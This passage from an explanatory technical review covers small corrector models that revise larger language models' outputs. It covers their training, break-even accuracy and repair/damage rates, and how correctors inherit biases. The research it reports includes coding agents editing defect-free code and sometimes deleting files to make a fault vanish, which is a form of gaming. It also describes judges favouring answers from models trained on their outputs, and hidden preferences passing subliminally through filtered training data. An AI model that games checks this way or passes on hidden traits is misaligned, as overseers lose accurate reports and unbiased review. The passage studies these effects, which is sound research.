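Both of these correctors read text from the generator, which can cause trouble when that text differs from what they saw in training. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a corrector that never reads a finished original answer. It is a small language model q_θ, and its probabilities multiply those of the generator:

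p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · q_θ(y | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Importance sampling draws samples from one distribution and reweights them so that they represent another. Here the generator supplies the samples and the small model supplies the weights.

The training loss has two parts:

L(θ) = −E[log q_θ(good answer | x)] + α · E[log q_θ(generator's answer | x)]

The first part of the formula raises the weight of good answers, and the second lowers the weight of what the generator would have written anyway. The setting α controls the strength of the second part, and results changed little for values between 0.00001 and 0.1. The mathematical case is weaker than Aligner's because this formula comes from a lower bound on the system's loss, and reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the loss falls. Aligner's training reduces an upper bound.

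The system applies the weights one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The generator proposes several candidates for the next token, the small model weights each candidate, and the system picks one at random in proportion to the weights, so the user sees text almost at once.

Suppose the generator has just written the subtraction in the booking code and proposes ten candidates for what comes next. Nine end the line and one is a plus sign. If the small model gives each line ending a weight of 0.05 and the plus sign a weight of 0.9, the totals are 0.45 and 0.9, so the code continues with a plus sign two times out of three. But if all ten candidates end the line, no weighting can produce a plus sign. The method can only favour what the generator already writes some of the time, so it is poorly suited to correcting the most consistent errors.

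The tests paired an 8B generator with a 1B corrector and a 14B generator with a 3B corrector, on general instructions, summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the answers, with preference scores adjusted for length. The importance-sampling corrector improved the generator's score in all 16 comparisons, by 3.0 points on average. Aligner-type correctors of the same sizes lowered the score in 15 of the 16, and one 8B generator fell from 70.1 to 45.4 on summaries.

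Aligner did very badly in this comparison, but the setup put it at a disadvantage. For the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, it was trained on "original" and "corrected" answers that were actually the rejected and preferred replies from a preference dataset. These are two separate replies to the same message, so the corrector had little chance to learn to copy an answer or make small edits. It was then used on the generator's answers, many of which were better than the rejected replies in its training data. The results show how badly a small corrector can do when its training pairs are not real corrections.

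The importance-sampling method also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. The developer must be able to intervene in generation at every token, which most closed models don't allow.

### Merging several candidates

An earlier design instead gave the corrector more of the generator's text. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a 250-million-parameter corrector called LMCor, which reads the input and five candidate outputs and writes a single final version. The training targets were the reference answers in existing datasets. The generator was PaLM-62B, a Google model about 250 times larger, except in the translation test, which used a 2.9-billion-parameter model.

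The table compares the generator alone, the same small model trained to do the task without candidates, and the generator with LMCor. The scores show how closely the outputs match reference texts, and higher is better.

| Task (measure) | Generator alone | Small model alone | Generator with LMCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
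| One-sentence summaries (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

LMCor improved on the generator in every task, but the middle column shows how much of the gain came from the training data alone. Without the generator, the small model did almost as well on restaurant descriptions and slightly better on summaries. Anyone with enough data to train a corrector should also train the same model to do the task directly, since that may work as well and cost less to run.

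Vernikos and colleagues also tested a perfect selector, which always picked the candidate closest to the reference. On restaurant descriptions it scored 37.1, compared with 45.6 for LMCor. Selection, like voting, cannot remove a fault that all the candidates share, but a corrector can edit it out.

### A trained validator for database queries

The newest of these systems, *VCoT-SQL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower task. It uses one model trained to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a second trained to correct the queries. The second model, called a validator, receives the question, a description of the database, the query and any error message from running it. It checks the tables, columns, conditions, grouping and data types in turn, then writes a final query.

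To make training data, Zhang and colleagues took correct queries and had a language model break them in specific ways, for instance by using the wrong column or mishandling a date. A model then wrote the reasoning that leads from the broken query back to a correct one. They kept an example only if the repaired query returned the same result as the original and the reasoning alone was enough to reproduce the repair, and 947 examples remained.

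They built the system on three base models and, for each one, compared the trained validator with the untrained base model in the same role. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result on BIRD, the hardest of their six test sets.

| Base model | No validator | Untrained validator | Trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.63 | 56.06 | 61.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.86 | 65.91 | 66.49 |
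| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-7B | 65.38 | 65.71 | 66.82 |

The trained validator raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of model and test set, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the untrained validators as unstable and often harmful. Untrained validators lowered accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations, by as much as 8.0 points, but six of those seven involved DeepSeek-Coder, which tended to write a new query instead of repairing the existing one. The other two models usually helped a little even without training, so training mattered most for DeepSeek-Coder.

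The gains are small because the trained validator repaired few of the wrong queries. With Qwen on BIRD, it repaired 1.83% of all queries and damaged 0.20%. About 35% of the queries were wrong to begin with, so it repaired roughly one wrong query in 19. Filtering the training examples accounted for almost half of the net gain, since a validator trained on unfiltered examples reached only 65.78% accuracy.

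Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, as the validator. It raised average accuracy over the six test sets by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the trained 7B validator, but brought no gain on one of them. Accuracy on BIRD reached 67.99%. A team that can afford to send every query to a strong model may not need to train a corrector, but training makes more sense for a team that needs a small or private one.

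### Choosing the corrector's size

The size a corrector needs depends on what it has to know. *Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model in which an answer is the sum of its content, which is hard to learn because it requires stored knowledge, and its style, which is much simpler. A corrector that reads the original answer is given the content, so it needs to learn only the change in style.

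The paper's experiments used small correctors, of up to about 3B parameters, trained for ethics, helpfulness or factual accuracy. The ethics and helpfulness corrections beat the uncorrected answers in every comparison with a basic model. The factual corrections lost more often than they won in eight of 12 comparisons, presumably because a small model lacks the facts that the larger one got wrong.

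Similarly, in Ji and colleagues' tests, going from a 7B to a 13B corrector slightly lowered average helpfulness on the safety sets and slightly raised average harmlessness. Size mattered more in mathematics, where a corrector has to recognise faulty reasoning. Lou and colleagues' 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 points, while a 2B corrector raised it by 6.1 in about half the time. A small model should be enough for the booking error, since the correction is always the same and the only difficulty is recognising which clients count both days.

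### How many unchanged examples to include

If every training pair contains a change, the corrector learns that every output needs one. With a generator that is right 90% of the time, it could then spoil many correct answers. Ji and colleagues' warm-up teaches the model how to copy but not when, so the main training set also needs examples in which the original was right and the target is identical. The most useful of these are correct answers that look like errors, which in the booking case would be requests from hotels that charge by the night. A sensible starting point is to make the share of unchanged examples match the share of right answers that the generator produces in use, though none of these papers tests that rule.

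A separate model can also make this decision. Ngweta and colleagues trained small classifiers, called inspectors, to score each answer between 0 and 1, and passed an answer to a corrector only if it scored below 0.5. A team can move that threshold without retraining anything. However, the inspectors' own contribution is unclear because the tests that used them also combined all three correctors.

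### Who or what supplies the corrections

Human corrections are expensive, so most teams have a stronger model write them. Ngweta and colleagues used only synthetic data and had an open 40B model write both the faulty and the improved answers. On BeaverTails, a GPT-4 judge preferred their corrected answers to Aligner's in 20% to 39% of cases. Aligner may have done better because it was trained on better corrections, written by people and GPT-4, but it was also the larger model, and some of its makers had built BeaverTails.

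Breaking correct outputs on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did, takes little effort and guarantees that the target is right, but the planted errors may differ from real ones. Even a close match may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes that a model made in multiplication, yet training on them did not teach the model to correct itself. That experiment concerned a model's own reasoning, and a separate corrector may learn more from such data, as the small gains in VCoT-SQL suggest. Still, the safest source is the generator's real errors, paired with checked corrections. Examples of a systematic error are easy to collect because the generator keeps making it.

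### Retraining when the generator changes

Correctors work to some extent on generators they weren't trained on. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that Welleck and colleagues' corrector worked about as well on a larger generator as a newly trained corrector did. LMCor, trained on candidates from PaLM-62B, also worked on outputs from Codex, a model from a different company.

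The risk is greatest when the new generator is better than the old one. On grammar correction, Vernikos and colleagues applied the same LMCor to three sizes of PaLM without retraining. It raised the 8B model's score from 48.6 to 61.9 and the 62B model's from 59.9 to 62.5, but lowered the 540B model's from 65.4 to 65.2. When they gave the corrector only one candidate, the 540B model's score fell to 63.6. The corrected scores were close together for all three sizes, so a corrector that brings a weak generator up to its own level can also bring a strong one down towards it.

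New generators also make unfamiliar errors. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured how often a trained reviewer of computer programs caught them. The reviewer rejected 91.0% of wrong programs with the kinds of planted error it had trained on and 84.0% of those with other planted errors. The rate fell to 79.0% when the errors came from a generator left out of training, and to 74.0% for genuine mistakes by independent systems. The reviewer still accepted 78.0% of correct programs in that last group, so it had not become stricter about everything.

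A team that changes its generator should test the old corrector on a sample of the new outputs, including plenty that are already right, before continuing to use it. If the corrector no longer helps, the team can retrain it on fresh errors or switch it off.

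## Checking that corrections repair more than they damage

A corrector's effect on accuracy depends on how often it repairs wrong outputs, how often it damages right ones, and how often the generator is right.

### The break-even accuracy

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are right. The repair rate a is the probability that a wrong output is right after correction, and the damage rate b is the probability that a right output is wrong after correction. After one pass, the right outputs are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

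p₁ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)a − pb. This is positive only if

p < a / (a + b)

A corrector that repairs 30% of wrong outputs and damages 10% of correct ones breaks even when the generator is right 75% of the time. If the generator is right half the time, then out of 100 outputs the corrector repairs 15 and damages 5, and accuracy rises to 60%. If the generator is right 80% of the time, the corrector repairs 6 and damages 8, and accuracy falls to 78%.

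The same corrector can help a weak generator and harm a better one. Welleck and colleagues' mathematics corrector broke even at a generator accuracy near 33%. It helped their very weak generator, but if it repaired and damaged answers at the same rates, it would harm almost any current model.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as a ratio, with a/b greater than p/(1 − p). That threshold is 3 when the generator is 75% right and 19 when it is 95% right. At 95%, even a corrector that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it damaged more than 1 in 19 right outputs. With a strong generator, then, leaving right outputs alone matters more than repairing many wrong ones. The trained validator in VCoT-SQL repaired few queries but damaged even fewer, so it broke even at a generator accuracy of around 94%.

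This assumes that a and b stay the same when the generator changes, but they often don't. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation mistakes, which are fairly easy to repair, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of the stronger DeepSeek's. If the repair rate falls as generators improve, the break-even point also falls.

The rates also depend on which model answers and which supplies the worked solution. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with a worked solution from Mistral in the prompt. The second attempt repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers and damaged 114 of 419 right ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and damaged 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

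### Repeated passes

If one pass helps, it is tempting to run several. With constant rates, the accuracy after pass t + 1 is

pₜ₊₁ = a + (1 − a − b)pₜ

This formula leaves accuracy unchanged at the break-even point, a/(a + b). Each pass multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 in the example. Repeated passes therefore bring accuracy closer to 75%, whether the generator starts at 80% (then 78%, 76.8% and 76.1%) or at 50% (then 60%, 66% and 69.6%).

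Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models, all now old. Using the two rates estimated from one round, they closely predicted the measured accuracy of the next several. When they artificially set the starting accuracy to different levels, accuracy still converged to the same value.

The formula also implies, implausibly, that if b is zero, repeated passes will raise accuracy to 100% however small a is. But a is zero for an error that the corrector shares with the generator, so no number of passes will repair that error.

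The assumption of constant rates fails in several ways. Correctors fix the easy errors first, so the average repair rate drops as the hard ones remain. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek gained almost nothing after its first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. Yang and colleagues also gave the model only its latest answer, and a corrector that sees earlier versions may behave differently from one pass to the next. Reitich predicted the accuracy of a two-step chain from the rates of each step. The prediction was 12 points off for one group of problems, and it came within 2 points only when calculated with that group's own rates. Measuring accuracy after the last pass is safer than calculating it from the first.

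### Fixing bugs that are not there

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured how often corrections repaired and damaged programs over long runs of bug-fixing. The test set had 20 programming-contest problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some right and some wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B looked for bugs in each program and fixed what they found, and the next pass started from the result. The models saw no tests and no history of earlier edits. In one version they made a single edit per pass, for the most important bug, and in the other they rewrote the whole file.

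The table gives the rates in percent, over all passes in a run, with randomness in the choice of words switched off.

| Model | Type of edit | Program at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | single | right | 6.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini | single | wrong | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini | whole file | right | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini | whole file | wrong | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen | single | right | 4.1 | 42.4 |
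| Qwen | single | wrong | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen | whole file | right | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen | whole file | wrong | 1.9 | 6.3 |

The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in seven of the eight rows, and in all eight when the researchers switched randomness on. Single edits did far more damage than whole-file edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep the logic consistent when it rewrites the whole file, whereas a single edit often needs another edit elsewhere.

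The rates also depend on whether the run started right or wrong, so they are not constant. For Gemini's whole-file edits, the formula a/(a + b) gives a final accuracy of about 20% with rates from runs that started right and 58% with rates from runs that started wrong.

Many runs ended in a cycle, with the model repeatedly adding and removing the same change. In one program, Gemini changed the length of a domain name from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back on the next pass, giving a plausible explanation each time. The question, much as in the booking case, was whether to count the last item. Some cycles alternated between a right and a wrong program, so the result depended on when the loop stopped. Single edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits.

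In the steering experiment, Wang-Lin and colleagues calculated the difference between Qwen's average internal activity on programs it confidently judged buggy and on programs it confidently judged clean. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity during bug-fixing stopped all edits, so every correct program survived and no buggy one was repaired. Adding it made Qwen slightly more likely to edit, but the model then tried to replace lines that were not in the file. Under strong steering, Qwen described a working "Hello, World!" program as both correct and buggy in the same sentence. The difference seems to control how readily Qwen edits without helping it tell real bugs from imaginary ones.

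These results are a poor guide to how a well-designed corrector would perform. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the prompt left out the contest problem, so the models had to infer the program's purpose from its code alone.

### The same question for stronger models

Few studies report both rates for recent models, but Stav and colleagues published the share of answers that changed in each direction, which lets us calculate both rates. The models in their study reviewed their own answers. All figures are percentages.

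| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard reasoning, open answers | 80.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert-level exam | 34.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 34 |

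Gemini 3 Pro did far less damage than the small models in the bug-fixing study. Even so, three of the four break-even points are within four percentage points of its initial accuracy, so the second pass could raise or lower accuracy only slightly.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) found a similar pattern on mathematics and reasoning questions. Repeated self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged and lowered GPT-5's. Only models with a damage rate below about 0.5% avoided a loss.

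Coding agents still make many unnecessary edits. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code. The models should have changed nothing, but they edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

Newer models did no better in *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), in which agents reviewed five defect-free proposed code changes five times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 100%, and Fable 5.1 in 80%. Fable also removed the new feature in another five runs. The sample of five changes is small, and Wynter's company sells a checker that the study found to prevent such edits.

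Both studies count edits, and many unneeded edits break nothing, so the figures give only an upper limit on the damage rate. Larger edits still give a model more chances to break something. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of programs, but its unneeded changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

### How to measure the two rates

To measure the corrector's effect, the team labels a sample of the generator's real outputs, both right and wrong. It then runs the corrector on all of them, labels the results by the same rule, and counts four groups: wrong outputs that became right, right outputs that became wrong, outputs that stayed right, and outputs that stayed wrong.

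Totals before and after correction don't show how many answers were repaired and how many were damaged. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. As Reitich points out, the model could have damaged 8 answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones, so the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The rule for what counts as a correct result needs care, because a label based only on whether the fault is gone would count deletions as repairs. Working alone, Fable 5.1 removed the planted defects in 80% of Wynter's runs, but in almost half of those it had deleted or emptied a file that the change had added, so its real repair rate was 45%.

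A strong generator produces few wrong outputs to test the corrector on. At 95% accuracy, a random sample of 200 contains about ten, and if the corrector repairs three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the repair rate runs from 11% to 60%. It is better to collect extra wrong outputs, estimate a and b separately, and take p from a random sample. The formula for p₁ then gives the net effect. Raw counts of repairs and damages from the enlarged sample would overstate the corrector's benefit, because wrong outputs are overrepresented in it.

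Measuring the damage rate, b, also takes a large sample. With a = 0.3 and a generator that is right 95% of the time, the corrector helps only if b is below about 1.6%. If a team sees no damage in n correct outputs, the upper limit on b is roughly 3/n, so it would need about 190 correct outputs with no damage to be reasonably confident that b is below that threshold.

In a random sample, the net effect depends only on the outputs that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In Zhang's test on 1,319 mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and damaged 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Repeated runs on the same task also add less information than runs on different tasks. Wynter ran each of 25 faulty changes five times, and Sonnet 5.5 alone made a successful repair in 46% of the runs. The interval for that rate is 37% to 54% if the 125 runs are treated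 as independent, but 28% to 63% if each change is treated as one unit.

The results then need breaking down by type of error, because the average may hide the systematic error that the corrector was meant to fix. Suppose that 20 of 100 wrong outputs are booking errors, and that the corrector repairs none of them but half of the other errors. The overall repair rate is 40%, but the client still gets the wrong number of days every time. In Wynter's results, each model working alone repaired at least 14 of 15 runs in which the defect was visible in the code, but only 5 to 19 of 45 in which the code broke a rule of the project's architecture.

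Correct outputs need the same treatment, especially those that resemble the error, such as the hotel bookings. Choosing the types in advance is best. Reitich found that a second model's choice between two answers lowered accuracy only on problems of six or more sentences. But sentence count was the most striking of six features the study tried, so the pattern may not appear in new data.

Repairs and damage need to be measured again when the corrector's prompt changes. When Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

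### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce damage is to tell the corrector that it may leave the output unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or abstain. On code that was already fixed, GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no edit in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%, and Sonnet 4.6 in 80.5%, up from 65.0%. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug without mentioning abstention did not help, and more reasoning made no significant difference.

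The new prompt reduced the agents' success on code that someone had already tried and failed to fix, but not on ordinary bugs. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the partly fixed code alone in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%, and Sonnet did so in 81.3%, up from 70.7%. The agents apparently mistook partial fixes for complete ones.

Models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how often they miss needed edits and how often they make unnecessary ones. *DoGBench* (2026) tested whether agents could tell when a software change required new documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both decided correctly in 81.2% of cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol caught 95.1% of the cases that needed an edit and correctly made no edit in only 48.6% of those that didn't, while Opus caught 79.3% and correctly made no edit in 85.7%. Opus would be the safer corrector for a strong generator, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be more useful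 for a weak one.

A rule that favours the original answer too strongly makes the corrector useless. In one of Zhang's tests, the system kept the first answer unless the model's review included an explicit request for a change. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before the review and the same 533 after it. Training can also teach a corrector to make fewer changes, as Aligner's warm-up does. Such safeguards matter more when the reviewer often rejects correct code.

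Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, use a more selective rule. A model that judges an answer wrong must also identify the first faulty step, and if it can't, the answer stands. This prevents corrections based on vague objections, but errors that the model detects and cannot locate go uncorrected.

Another remedy is to correct an output only when it seems likely enough to be wrong. If w is the estimated probability that it is wrong, and one damaged output costs as much as λ missed repairs, correction is worthwhile when

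w × a > λ × (1 − w) × b

With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and λ = 1, the threshold for w is 25%. If damage counts three times as much (λ = 3), the threshold rises to 50%, and the system no longer makes the repairs it would have made when w was between 25% and 50%.

Zhang trained small classifiers to decide from a model's first answer alone whether the model should revise it. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% when the classifier chose which to revise. But on causal inference, Qwen3-Coder scored 56.1% at first and 83.7% when it revised every answer, and the classifier blocked so many good revisions that the score stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that the test questions were separate from the training questions. A team should compare any such filter with revising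 every answer as well as with revising none.

Limiting the number of passes limits both the harm from a bad corrector and the benefit from a good one. In the example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, stopping after one pass prevents a further 3-point loss for a generator that starts at 80%, but also prevents a further 15-point gain for one that starts at 50%.

More elaborate stopping rules depend on the result of each pass. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), simple retrying made the output worse in 22.7% of corrections. A system that stopped when progress stalled, broke out of cycles and could return to an earlier version reduced this to 8.2%. But Liu and Meng found that asking the model for its confidence, in order to decide when to stop, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

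Stopping when an earlier version comes back loses few repairs. If the corrector always gives the same response to the same input, it loses none, because the loop will never produce anything new. The team still has to decide which version in the cycle to keep, and the corrector's edits don't settle this because it produced each version as a correction of another.

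## How a corrector acquires the generator's biases

A corrector can't repair an error that it shares with the generator, and it can acquire a shared error in four ways. Both models may have learned the error from the same pretraining text. The corrector may have learned it from biased corrections. The corrector may favour text that resembles its own, or the generator's answer may sway it before it has worked out an answer itself. Fixing one of these problems usually leaves some of the others in place.

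### Shared pretraining

Developers usually build a corrector by further training a pretrained language model, so it starts with any biases that model learned from its pretraining text. The clearest evidence that such biases persist through further training comes from reward models, which are similar to correctors because developers retrain language models to score answers the way people would.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version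 to forms of "Freedom". Across 27 positive questions of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. Across 27 negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, the pattern was reversed. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pair of reward models on identical data to see whether the difference would disappear. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, the two models became close after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after the same number.

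These tests used one-word answers, the two trained models were small, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is very different from making a coding error. But Aligner's corrector was trained on only 50,000 examples and VCoT-SQL's on 947, so correctors probably retain at least as much from their base models as these reward models did.

A formula that Christian and colleagues use shows why the base model is hard to escape in reinforcement learning. The usual method rewards good outputs and penalises drift from the base model, and its ideal result is

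p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model is 99 times as likely to approve the booking code as to reject it. The reward for rejecting it must then exceed the reward for approving it by about 4.6/β just to make the two equally likely, since e^4.6 is about 99. If few training examples involve bookings, training won't produce that difference in reward.

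The remedy is to build the corrector on another model family, but this helps only where the two families' biases differ. Both will probably have learned any mistake that is common across the web. Switching families also doesn't correct bias in the training examples, since two families trained on the same biased corrections will both learn the bias.

### Biased corrections

Take one request and one draft. Let q(y) be the probability that the labeller (the person or model supplying the corrections) writes correction y, and let p_θ(y) be the probability that the corrector does. The expected training loss is

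−Σ q(y) log p_θ(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p_θ)

The entropy H(q) depends only on the labeller. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the corrector's distribution is from the labeller's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the corrector reproduces the labeller's distribution exactly, whether or not the labeller is right.

Suppose the labeller forgets that this client counts both days and leaves the answer at 4 for 90% of such bookings. The corrector with the lowest possible loss will also leave the answer at 4 with probability 0.9. Training on more examples from the same labeller only brings the corrector closer to that probability, and it would appear to do very well on a test set from the same labeller.

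Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. If the labeller writes the correct answer, 5, in 70% of cases and various wrong numbers in the rest, a corrector that always gives its most probable answer will write 5 every time and be more accurate than the labeller. Training favours the most common label, much as a vote does, so it averages out random errors but keeps systematic ones.

The labeller is often a model, as it was for much of Aligner's training data. A reviewer can also pick up a bias from examples in its prompt, without any training. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) put example verdicts in the prompt of a model that judged answers to questions about videos. Examples skewed towards approval raised its acceptance rate to 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. In one test with that skew, the model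 accepted 58.0% of answers, compared with 56.5% for people. Too many approvals among the examples therefore seem more dangerous for a reviewer than too many rejections, because they lead it to accept wrong answers.

### Preference leakage

A generator trained on text from the model that later reviews it can also pick up that model's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

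The leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than its average across both teachers. If each student won 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, its average would be 50%, and the score would be 20% because 60 is 20% more than 50. The table shows how the score for one pair of students fell as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data.

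| Source of the training data | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9 |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8 |

Not every pair of teachers showed the effect. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores between −0.1% and 1.7%, while the pairs that included Gemini scored 16% or more. Comparing two judges does not show which one is wrong, so Li and colleagues ran a further test with human labels. GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from models trained on its outputs 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them.

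The judges were little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. The answers did carry distinctive traits, because a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart succeeded 82.4% of the time. A team that trains a small generator on a large model's outputs and then uses the large model to review the generator's work is therefore likely to get lenient reviews, and asking the reviewer whether it recognises the text will not reveal the problem.

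### Subliminal learning

Removing visible signs of a bias from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them. When the student started as the same model as the teacher, it could come to favour cats as well.

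Cloud and colleagues attributed this transfer to shared initial weights, and found none between models whose initial weights differed. Under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Most later tests agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, while its control scored 9.3%.

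In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) detected transfer even between small models with different initial weights, pretraining data and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

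In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its written numbers, and students built on the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Using a different base model is therefore a better precaution when a corrector learns from written corrections than when it learns from the labeller's probabilities.

A model can pass on a preference just by labelling another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student model write five lists of numbers per prompt, and a judge biased towards one animal picked the best and worst. The student and judge were copies of the same Qwen model. Training on the judge's choices moved the student towards that animal, and swapping the labels moved it away. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found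 that a judge's scores could also pass on a preference during reinforcement learning, but the shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge and student came from different model families.

All of this evidence concerns preferences and skills that researchers planted on purpose, mostly in small models. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it generally disappeared when the student's test prompt differed from its training prompt. The effect is still a reason not to rely on filtering alone when the labeller and the corrector have the same base model.

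The remedy for biased corrections is to get labels from people or from models in a family unrelated to the generator and the corrector. Mixing labellers with different biases makes their errors less systematic, so training can average out more of them. But people may share the generator's mistake, and a labeller who works for hotels would leave the booking at 4 too. New labellers also don't remove the biases a corrector acquired in pretraining.

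### When a student outgrows its labeller

The argument about the training loss assumes that the corrector can match its labeller exactly and that training continues until it does. In practice, a model can end up more accurate than the one that labelled its training data, which Burns and colleagues (2023) named weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that they trained a GPT-4-level model only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

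*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the result to complementary knowledge. A student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% with a supervisor that is only 70% accurate, because each has knowledge that the other lacks. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved for a simple model that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and draw on its own pretraining for harder ones.

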